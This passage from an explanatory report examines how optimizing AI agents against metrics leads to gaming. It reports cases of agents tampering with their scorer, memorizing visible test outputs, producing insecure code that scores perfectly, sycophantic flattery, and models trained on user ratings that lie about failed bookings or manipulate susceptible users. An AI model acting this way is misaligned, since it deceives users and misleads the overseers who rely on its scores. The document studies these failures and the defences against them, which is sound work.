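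Selection can fail even when errors have thin tails, if the errors depend on value. In one of the paper's counterexamples, candidates of middling value have noisy scores and all other candidates have exact scores. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling candidates with large errors, so stricter selection eventually stops finding better candidates.

### Best-of-n selection

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as selection becomes stronger. A language model wrote n answers to a request, and a proxy reward model picked the best one. Because human judgments are expensive, a larger "gold" reward model replaced people and provided the training data for the proxy models. The researchers could therefore compare each winner's proxy score with its gold score.

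As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures the strength of selection, α the initial benefit and β the harm from selecting too strongly. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using results with up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data led to better gold scores.

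The initial rise in the gold score suggests that gaming isn't always easier to find than real improvement. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the later fall, because with such errors the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection picks answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors depend on an answer's true value.

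Picking one of 20 variants gives a d of 1.4, compared with 3.2 for one of 60,000. A single choice among 20 is therefore fairly mild selection, but an automatic search over many rounds can be much stronger. The peak's location depends on the proxy, so a team can't use these experiments to determine how much selection is safe for its own metric.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the safe amount of selection depends on the proxy's training data. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so further gains require far more data.

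They conclude that d² should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For best-of-n selection, the number of candidates should therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. If the result carries over to agents, a team that has tuned an automatic grader on a few hundred expert judgments should not use it to search through many thousands of prompts.

Another approach is to be pessimistic about unusual candidates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict how a reward model internally represents typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unusual, which is also when the reward model is least reliable. They therefore chose the answer with the highest value of

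reward − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school math (GSM8K), harder math (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). "Peak" is the best result for any number of candidates up to 512.

| Problems | Reward only: peak | Reward only: 512 candidates | With penalty: peak | With penalty: 512 candidates | Penalty only: 512 candidates |
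|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the only set the network was trained on. On the other two sets, with 512 candidates, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked better. Much of the benefit there came from relying less on a poor metric.

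A team could apply the same idea to agents by deducting points from a variant if it behaves unlike those on which experts have checked the metric, for example if its conversations are much shorter. But the deduction would also penalize breakthroughs, such as a new tool that changes how the agent works. Having experts review unusual winners costs more, but they can tell whether a variant is a breakthrough or is exploiting a loophole in the metric.

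## Experiments on gaming in agents selected over many rounds

In several experiments from 2026, a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent or a program, and an automatic search keeps rewrites according to a score. Most of the experiments involve writing code, because hidden tests can then show whether a high score is deserved. If the score does not hold up on those tests, the search may have overfitted its tasks or exploited a flaw in the metric. Researchers often call both reward hacking, and their data do not always separate the two.

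### High scores that did not hold up

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses for agents that fill in missing code in real software projects. Each task checks whether the code works and whether it withstands a known attack. The starting harness passed both checks on 46.7% of the 30 tasks used for the search. In one variant of the search, the model rewriting the harness could read the scorer's raw error messages, and any rewrite that did not lower the share of working code was accepted. The winning agent from this search scored 100% on both checks, but when the researchers read its runs, they found that its code was not secure.

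They blame the acceptance rule because it used scores from the same tasks the search was optimizing for. But the rule didn't use the security score, so it can't fully explain why that score became perfect. The raw error messages are at least as plausible a cause, and the variant introduced both changes together.

Yu and colleagues also ran the search method from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), with functionality and security combined into a single reward. The method keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one as a parent, and has it modify its own code to produce a new agent. The agents cannot change how the archive works or how the search picks parents. The search repeatedly produced agents that assumed every task contained a type of bug common among the 30 search tasks. Security rose by 20 points on those tasks but did not rise on 30 held-out tasks with other types of bugs. On a second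 benchmark, it rose by 10.7 points on the search tasks and 3.6 on the held-out ones. These samples are small, and the 20-point rise corresponds to six tasks.

This is overfitting, which a held-out set reveals. The perfect score is more worrying because the code was insecure on the same tasks where the metric counted it as secure.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied searches over programs instead of agents. Their 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. The coding agent sees tests of individual features, while hidden tests combine these features in ways the written specification requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the results, while a hidden test does both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. With Claude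 Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy.

Longer searches did not reliably shrink this gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. One search for a C compiler found a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but then chose a program that had memorized the expected outputs of the visible tests. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

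However, deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agents built features that worked separately but not together, which is closer to unfinished work than to gaming. The hidden tests may also be harder, so even an agent that doesn't try to exploit the tests can have a large gap between its visible and hidden scores. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler. The gap shows how much the visible score overstates quality, but not how often agents gamed the tests.

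Selecting on visible scores can still produce real improvements. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nine language models each improved a very simple harness using 160 visible tasks. All nine final harnesses beat the starting one on 448 hidden tasks, by 6.2 to 16.6 points, though the researchers ran each model only once. Most of the gain came from web research tasks, for which the starting harness had no dedicated search tools. A production team's existing harness is unlikely to have that gap. On office tasks, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +3.3 points.

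### Access to the scorer

Yu and colleagues also tested what happens if an agent can edit the files that score it. Their usual protections run each evaluation in an isolated environment without network access and restore the scoring files after every rewrite. When they switched these protections off, the agent immediately targeted the scoring program, and the run reported 100% on every measure. The search that produced insecure code with a perfect score had all these protections in place.

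A candidate can also game a scorer that it cannot edit. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. AlphaEvolve can't modify the function that scores its programs, yet reward hacking was a frequent problem. One participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Another participant's program changed what "length" meant for a list, which can cause a scorer that relies on length to give the wrong score.

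Production metrics have the same weakness if they depend on something the agent controls. Suppose a support agent labels each conversation as resolved or unresolved, and the metric counts the "resolved" labels. A variant that applies that label more generously will score higher, even without access to the metric's code.

AlphaEvolve's interface includes a second model that checks each planned experiment for known loopholes. Users can also add metrics to cross-check the main score. The check caught common problems in advance, but new exploits still appeared during the searches. Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind based these findings on interviews, messages and usage data, and do not report how often gaming occurred. The searches were for record-breaking mathematical constructions, which may reward unusual programs more than everyday agent work does.

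### A search in which reward hacking declined

The main evidence against the idea that repeated selection leads to more gaming comes from Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that does AI research by editing and testing code. Each round works like this:

1. The agent works on a set of tasks with a fixed budget. It sees a public score for each solution it tries.
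2. It submits one solution per task, which AIDE² scores on private data that the agent never sees.
3. The average private score becomes the agent's grade.
4. A second agent reads the earlier agents and their grades, and rewrites the best agent so far.
5. The rewrite becomes the new incumbent if it gets a higher grade.

In an eight-day run, AIDE² tested the starting agent and 99 proposed rewrites, and accepted seven of them. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco AI's production agent, which the company had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

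Srikanth and colleagues then measured reward hacking on a type of task that was not used in the run. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into the training programs of three kinds of neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there.

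| Agent | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Agent accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Final agent, accepted at step 85 | 32% |
| Weco AI's production agent | 39% |

The rates are based on 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, with three runs per pair. The starting agent therefore hacked on 21 pairs and the final agent on 12. If we treat the pairs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, roughly half the decline. The same kernel may appear in several pairs, which would make the result less certain. The final agent's advantage over the production agent is only three pairs and could easily be chance.

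The definition also counts only kernels that are faster in isolation, so an agent that found fewer speedups would have a lower hacking rate even if it were no more careful. The rate is therefore easier to interpret alongside the number of genuine speedups.

The researchers report these rates for only one lineage of agents. Two other complete runs, which accepted two and four rewrites, might have shown a different trend. All five researchers are affiliated with Weco AI, whose production agent wrote the rewrites and served as the comparison. Four of them also wrote *SpecBench*, so the two studies aren't independent, although their results point in different directions.

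### Why it may have declined

The most likely explanation is that selection used the private score, so tricks that raised the public score but failed on private data did not help an agent get selected. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score. A search guided by that score might have accepted them. Some of these reversals must be due to noise, however.

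Srikanth and colleagues say the search never explicitly optimized for the decline. It didn't optimize for kernels, but the private grade did reward solutions that held up outside the visible test. The kernel experiment measures much the same thing, so the decline is less surprising than it first seems. To show that the private grade caused it, the researchers would need a comparison run that selected on the public score.

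The final agent's code suggests a simpler mechanism. Every prompt for writing code said that a private dataset would determine the score and that the model should prefer robust solutions. That sentence alone could account for much of the change, though the researchers say they can't tell from their data which rewrites mattered. Another new rule was meant to avoid solutions that scored high by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs, they found it had never changed the agent's choice.

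The final agent also repaired a faulty scorer. On one task, the private scoring script crashed on all test cases whenever one failed, and the agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair probably also raised the agent's own grade, because the agent no longer lost credit for all the other cases when one failed. An honest agent and one that optimized only for its grade would both have made this repair, so it tells us little about which kind the search favors. It does show that an agent's code could affect how the private scoring ran, and a harmful patch might have used the same access.

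### How the designs differ

The table compares the searches by the data they used for selection, the candidates' influence on the scorer, and whether the search tracked a second objective.

| Search | Data used for selection | Influence on the scorer | Second objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Harness, raw error messages | tasks the rewriting model learns from | blocked | measured, but ignored when accepting rewrites | perfect score, insecure code |
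| Harmony Harness, no protections | tasks the rewriting model learns from | direct | measured | agent tampered with the scorer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, run by Yu and colleagues | tasks the rewriting model learns from | none reported | merged into one score | agents fitted to the search tasks |
| SpecBench | visible tests | none reported | none | gap persisted, few deliberate exploits |
| AlphaEvolve | user's scoring function | through program output | optional | frequent exploits, no rate given |
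| AIDE² | private data | one agent patched a script | none | hacking rate fell |

AIDE² is the only search in the table that selected on data hidden from the candidates, and the only one with a reported decline. But the searches also differ in tasks, models and definitions of gaming, so the table can't show that hiding the data caused the decline.

### What hidden grades can prevent

A hidden grade protects against tricks that depend on knowing the test data, but like the fresh tests discussed earlier, it does not fix a flawed metric. Live traffic is already hidden in this sense, because a support agent cannot see next week's conversations in advance.

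The private data worked well in AIDE² partly because good performance on new data is the goal of many of its tasks, such as training a predictive model. The kernel experiment compared speed in an artificial test with a different kind of hidden measure, speed in actual use, which is closer to what a user wants. For a support team, the expert checks mentioned earlier serve the same purpose.

Hidden grades, like any selection set, also become less reliable with reuse, so the final AIDE² grade of 0.778 is probably inflated. But results on four outside benchmarks suggest that much of the improvement was real. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the average percentile rank rose from 67.8 to 72.2, compared with 70.8 for the production agent.

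A team can also have new designs checked by a reviewer that can't see the test data. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses that protect agents against malicious instructions. Before each new harness is tested, a separate model reviews it without seeing the tasks used in the search. The reviewer sends the harness back if its rules depend on superficial details, such as a particular file name that an attacker could easily change.

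When Li and colleagues repeated three searches without the reviewer, the selected harnesses scored as well or better on the search tasks but an average of 19.5 points lower on held-out tasks. They also contained more than twice as many rules tied to specific wording in the benchmark. Only the reviewer changed, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison between different systems, although three searches are a small sample. A support team could copy the idea by asking someone who has not seen the test conversations to read the winning prompt.

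### Selecting on more than one objective

Measuring a second objective can reveal variants that improve one metric at the expense of another. Li and colleagues measured useful work as well as resistance to attacks, because a harness that refuses every request would look perfectly safe if they measured only attack resistance.

The result depends on how the search combines the objectives. A weighted average lets a large gain in one metric make up for a loss in the other. Yu and colleagues instead used the Tchebycheff rule, which judges a variant by its largest weighted shortfall:

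shortfall = largest value of weight × (best score seen so far − variant's score)

Suppose the best scores a support team has seen are 70% of conversations resolved and 95% free of critical errors. Variant A scores 70% and 85%, and variant B scores 66% and 88%. With equal weights, A has the higher average, 77.5% compared with 77%. But B ranks higher under the Tchebycheff rule, which compares each variant's largest shortfall from the best scores, because its largest shortfall is 7 points and A's is 10. The Harmony Harness search applies this rule with several sets of weights and keeps a separate incumbent for each.

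The table shows the share of the 30 search tasks on which the resulting agents wrote code that was both working and secure.

| Selection rule | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| No evolution | 46.7% |
| Security only | 46.7% |
| Functionality only | 56.7% |
| Hard constraint | 60.0% |
| Weighted average | 70.0% |
| Tchebycheff rule | 76.7% |

Both rules that optimized the two objectives together did better than selecting on either one alone. The hard constraint did less well, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the search not rewarding security beyond the required minimum. A guardrail metric in an A/B test has the same limit, since it does not favor the safer of two acceptable variants. The Tchebycheff rule and the weighted average differed by only two tasks when measured on the same tasks the search used, which is weak evidence for choosing one over the other.

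The held-out results are more informative. The full Harmony Harness method kept 55% of its security gain on tasks with unfamiliar bugs, and 50% on the second benchmark. The other methods kept at most 34%. But Harmony Harness also separates general improvements from benchmark-specific ones and removes rules fitted to particular tasks. These features may explain the difference better than the second objective does.

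Separate averages for two objectives also may not show how often an agent meets both in the same conversation. If an agent resolves 80% of conversations and avoids critical errors in 90%, it may do both in 70% to 80% of them. The figure is 70% if every error occurs in a conversation that the agent resolved. A team that cares about resolutions without critical errors should therefore count them directly.

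A second objective reduces gaming only if gaming the first makes the second worse. The search with raw error messages measured both functionality and security, and both reached 100%. A support agent could similarly raise its resolution rate and lower its response time by ending conversations early. Repeat contacts would be a more useful second metric than response time.

### Evaluators that change with the agents

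A fixed automatic grader gives a long search many chances to find its weaknesses. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let the grader evolve together with the agents. The search proceeds in stages:

1. During each stage, one grader stays fixed and scores all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops new graders and tests them on held-out examples with known correct answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a paper.
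3. At the end of the stage, a new grader takes over only if it does better on these examples.
4. The search deletes all scores that depended on the old grader, and the new one scores earlier work again when needed.

The search compares cautious estimates of accuracy to avoid promoting a grader that was merely lucky on a small sample. Each estimate is a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S and F are the grader's numbers of correct and incorrect answers. At the 5th percentile, a grader with 9 correct answers out of 10 gets an estimate of 64%, and one with 90 out of 100 gets 84%. The estimates don't protect against errors in the human labels.

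Iacob and colleagues evolved agents that write scientific papers and agents that review them. A reviewer evolved under a fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Whenever a reviewer was replaced, the researchers therefore collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the human decisions, but it was less accurate overall than the more lenient reviewer.

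Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the papers from the new writing agent, compared with 21.8% from the agent evolved under a fixed reviewer at the same search cost. The new method produced one of the four reviewers, but without that reviewer the averages are still 42% and 26%. No human reviewers read the papers, so the new agent may write better papers or may just be better at persuading AI reviewers.

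The coding results are more convincing because tests determine whether the code works. On the benchmark DeepSWE, an agent evolved with a changing code reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for one evolved without the reviewer. However, the search used the reviewer in addition to the tests. The gain shows that a changing reviewer can help find better agents, but not whether those agents game the metric less.

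A support team that filters variants with an automatic grader could adopt the same procedure. It would keep a set of expert-graded conversations out of the search, replace the grader only when a new one agrees better with the experts, and then rescore the incumbent. To make the grader stricter, the team should choose examples more selectively than Iacob and colleagues, who rewarded reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers whether or not the papers were good. It could use conversations that the old grader passed but the experts judged to be failures.

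## When the metric is user approval or engagement

In the coding experiments, hidden tests could expose a program that only looked good. Many production metrics have no such check because they record what users say or do, such as clicking a thumbs-up, sending another message or coming back the next day. Unlike a test result, a user's rating depends partly on how the answer makes them feel.

### How user feedback differs from a test suite

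*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) explains why users may reward a bad answer. People like answers that support their views, and they rate an answer before they feel its consequences. They also can't see everything the agent does. For example, a customer who reads that a refund is on its way can't tell whether the agent requested it. A few users may reward harmful answers on purpose.

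Paid annotators make some of the same mistakes, but the model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade it. It does get information about a user from the conversation, and sometimes from stored memories, so it can adapt to what pleases that person.

The best-known result is sycophancy, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) defines as a language model's tendency to flatter and affirm the user, even when the user is wrong. A sycophantic model may give up a correct answer when the user objects, or assure people who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes such models as tailoring answers to look better to the person judging them without improving the answers, so sycophancy is a form of metric gaming when the metric is approval. Yang and colleagues cite studies linking sycophancy to overconfidence, dependence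 on the model and worse problem solving by novices.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

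The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in reinforcement learning, a training stage that makes highly rated answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

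Before the launch, the offline tests generally looked good. OpenAI's A/B tests compare ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the users in a small one seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy either, although the company had discussed the risk. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

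By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. The next day it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Training on user ratings probably made the model more agreeable, and a launch decision based on approval let that version through. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing the training had increased. We can't tell how much each change contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published neither the A/B results nor a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal.

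OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to let some volunteers try models before release. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

Approval ratings are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After learning from example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after the next stage, in which they learned which of two answers people prefer. That stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase came after a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, not approval.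 After that stage, the model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 94% of the time, up from 82%.

These results suggest that variants built on different models can differ in sycophancy before anyone trains them on approval, so a team that selects by approval may favor the more sycophantic variant. The results don't contradict OpenAI's account, because none of the three models was tuned on live users' ratings the way GPT-4o was.

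### Models trained to please simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when training on user feedback goes much further. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Other language models play the users and rate its answers from 1 to 10.
2. The researchers take the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.
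3. They train the model to produce more answers like the good examples and fewer like the bad ones.

Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behavior in all four settings. It encouraged users who wanted to gamble or take drugs, and it agreed with extreme political views. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks. In the fourth setting, users wanted to book a trip or an event, but the booking tool always failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of making it. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

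The researchers then made most users in the therapy-like setting reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their background information, and it behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. In the main experiment, this information described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, the two groups differed only in their favorite color, and the model still learned to tell them apart.

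In another version, half of the users were susceptible, but nothing in their opening messages distinguished them, so the model could identify them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of the others.

The remedies often failed. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy-like setting. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed no change when only 2% of users were susceptible.

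The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that some details, such as a booking tool that always fails, are unrealistic. The experiments show that training can find a small susceptible group, but they don't measure how common such users are in real traffic.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the more popular message. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

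The table shows results for text feedback on 1,024 new items per task. "Win rate" is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's. The last two columns show the percentage of messages that a grader model flagged for the problem.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5 | misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
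| Sales, Llama | 55.9 | misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0 | disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9 | disinformation | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5 | disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4 | disinformation | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behavior more in posts. El and Zou use the term "Moloch's Bargain" for this trade-off, in which models compete more successfully but become less honest and less safe. The trade-off appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

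Some of the paper's headline percentages describe small absolute changes. The reported 188.6% increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024 from Llama, and in two of the three grader runs, Llama's rate was the same before and after training. The abstract also pairs the 14.0% rise with a 6.3% sales gain that came from the other training method.

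El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% relative to the untrained models. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the audience. Engagement and accuracy can also improve together, as they did in the Llama row for social media.

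Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 cases (56%) when asked which of two would make them more likely to buy. But they never received the product, and a buyer might discover an error in the description only after delivery. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description it was given did not mention the material.

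Both studies used training, which optimizes the metric more strongly than picking among a few variants does. In El and Zou's simpler method, the audience chose the better of two messages each time, which is weaker selection than choosing one of 20 variants. But the model then trained on about a thousand winning messages, so even a slight preference for exaggeration could add up. A team that chooses among prompts can only select behavior that one of them already produces. We should therefore expect smaller effects from a single choice, though repeated rounds can add to them.

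### A live chatbot tuned for engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned a chatbot for engagement with real users. It covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained reward models, mainly on annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging, and used them to improve the chat model. After the public launch, Meta tested each of eight new versions in a seven-day A/B test.

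The tests measured breadth, which is how regularly people use the chatbot, and depth, which is the average amount of use among people who use it. Seven of the eight versions improved both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

In the eighth case, version 12, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from real users, the reward model had scored this version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted version 12 to the reward model. This version also used far more emojis. Meta now aims to keep a new version's reward-model win rate over its predecessor below 65%.

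The live test caught a version that scored well on the reward model but did not please users. It could not show whether more engagement was good for users, because engagement was the goal. The paper's main quality measures include emojis, refusals and preachy tone, but not sycophancy. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which could mean the chatbot became friendlier or flattered users more.

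Depth can also mislead on its own. Suppose half of the users spend ten minutes a week with a chatbot and the other half spend two, so the average is six. If a new version drives away all the light users, depth rises to ten minutes even though total use falls. Breadth would fall too, so it is safer to use both metrics.

### Guardrail metrics

Chou and colleagues give app crashes and customer service contacts as examples of guardrail metrics, which must not get worse. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that tuned a shopping platform's strategy over five rounds of live tests. Its second strategy raised sales by 2.6% and had the largest gain in clicks, 1.2%, but made every guardrail metric worse. Selecting on clicks alone would have favored it. The fifth strategy raised sales by 4.8% and improved all the guardrails, which included watch time and orders across the platform. The five rounds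 took eight days in total, so the guardrails could detect only harm that appears quickly.

A guardrail that blocks a variant only when a metric worsens by a statistically significant amount can miss real harm in small tests. Suppose 30% of customers contact support again within two days, and a new variant raises this to 32%. With 1,000 conversations per variant, a one-sided test at the 5% level would block the variant only 25% of the time.

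The team can instead launch a variant only if the data rule out an increase of 2 points or more. The harmful variant then passes only 5% of the time. But with 1,000 conversations per variant, a harmless variant passes only 25% of the time. With 10,000 per variant, the harmless variant passes about 93% of the time.

Averages can still hide harm to a small group. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to bad advice and their rate of repeat contacts doubles from 30% to 60%. The overall rate rises by only 0.6 points, and detecting that rise takes about 93,000 conversations per variant by the usual rule of thumb. If the team can identify users at risk, it should measure those users' results separately.

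A guardrail that measures approval again adds little. OpenAI's A/B tests already combined ratings, preferences and usage.

### Delayed outcomes

Some outcomes can be measured only after users have had time to find out whether the agent was right. A support team can count repeat contacts and refunds that never arrived, and a shop can count returned products. In Williams and colleagues' booking setting, the team could catch false confirmations by checking whether each confirmed booking existed, but it would also have to count requests that ended without a booking to catch a model that talks users out of booking.

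Retention, the share of users who stay, is harder to interpret. Chou and colleagues point out that highly engaged users tend to stay longer even if raising engagement doesn't cause anyone to stay. Even a real rise in retention may come from users becoming dependent on the agent. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has a similar limit, because some people may enjoy flattery for months.

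Delayed outcomes are often noisy, and waiting for them slows a launch. A team can launch based on a faster metric and check the delayed outcomes with a holdback, but only if the harm in the meantime is small and reversible. That is usually true of a wrong delivery date but may not be true of bad medical advice.

### Expert review

Experts can check facts and actions that users can't see. T-Tech wanted its support agent to automate more conversations while making critical errors in fewer than 5% of those that experts reviewed. The experts reviewed 722 conversation segments and found critical errors in 0.7% of them (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%). Stoianov and colleagues report that experts found at least one error of any kind in 9.3% of the agent's conversations, compared with 25.9% for the old bot.

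A limit set in advance also makes the experts' findings harder to overrule. OpenAI's testers had only a vague impression that something was wrong, while the metrics were favorable.

Reviewers should read real conversations, because behavior that appears only with certain users may not show up on standard test prompts. If 2% of conversations contain a harmful answer, a random sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one, but reviewers still have to recognize the harm. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, automatic graders could identify open encouragement of harmful behavior but sometimes missed subtler steering.

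### When approval is the best evidence available

Despite these problems, user approval may be the best evidence a team has. Users know what they wanted, and other judges make mistakes too. At T-Tech, an automatic judge calibrated on human ratings compared two versions of the agent using templates of good operator answers. It preferred one version in 74% of non-tied comparisons, but in the live trial that version's automation rate was 5.8 points lower than the other's. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

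This argument is strongest when users can check the result immediately, such as when they ask an agent to shorten an email. It is weaker for medical or financial advice, and for claims about what the agent did when users couldn't see it. The same product can receive both kinds of request. OpenAI said it had not focused enough on people who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had grown over the previous year.

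A team can test how far to trust approval by asking experts to review a sample of approved conversations from each variant. Suppose users approve of 70% of variant A's conversations and 66% of B's, and experts find that the agent was correct in 80% of A's approved conversations and 88% of B's. Then 56% of A's conversations are both approved and correct (0.70 × 0.80), compared with 58% of B's (0.66 × 0.88).

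With 400 reviewed conversations per variant, the 8-point difference in correctness has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so A's approvals are very probably less reliable. The 2-point difference in the combined share has a standard error of at least 1.8 points, so it doesn't show that B is better overall, but it does cast doubt on A's 4-point lead in approval.

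## What tournament economics predicts

An engineer who proposes a new prompt may get a bonus when it wins an A/B test, and a vendor may get a contract when its agent beats a rival's. Economists call such a contest a rank-order tournament because the prize depends only on who finishes first, not on the size of the lead.

### Effort, luck and the size of the prize

The standard model comes from Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. Two identical workers compete, and each one's output is

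output = effort + luck

The worker with the higher output earns W₁ and the other earns the smaller amount W₂. Both care only about their average pay and the cost of their effort. Worker 1 chooses the effort μ₁ that maximizes

P × W₁ + (1 − P) × W₂ − C(μ₁)

where P is the chance of winning and C the cost of effort. Worker 1 wins if worker 2's luck exceeds worker 1's by less than μ₁ − μ₂. If G is the cumulative distribution function of this difference in luck and g its density, then P = G(μ₁ − μ₂). Setting the derivative with respect to μ₁ to zero gives the first-order condition:

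(W₁ − W₂) × g(μ₁ − μ₂) = C′(μ₁)

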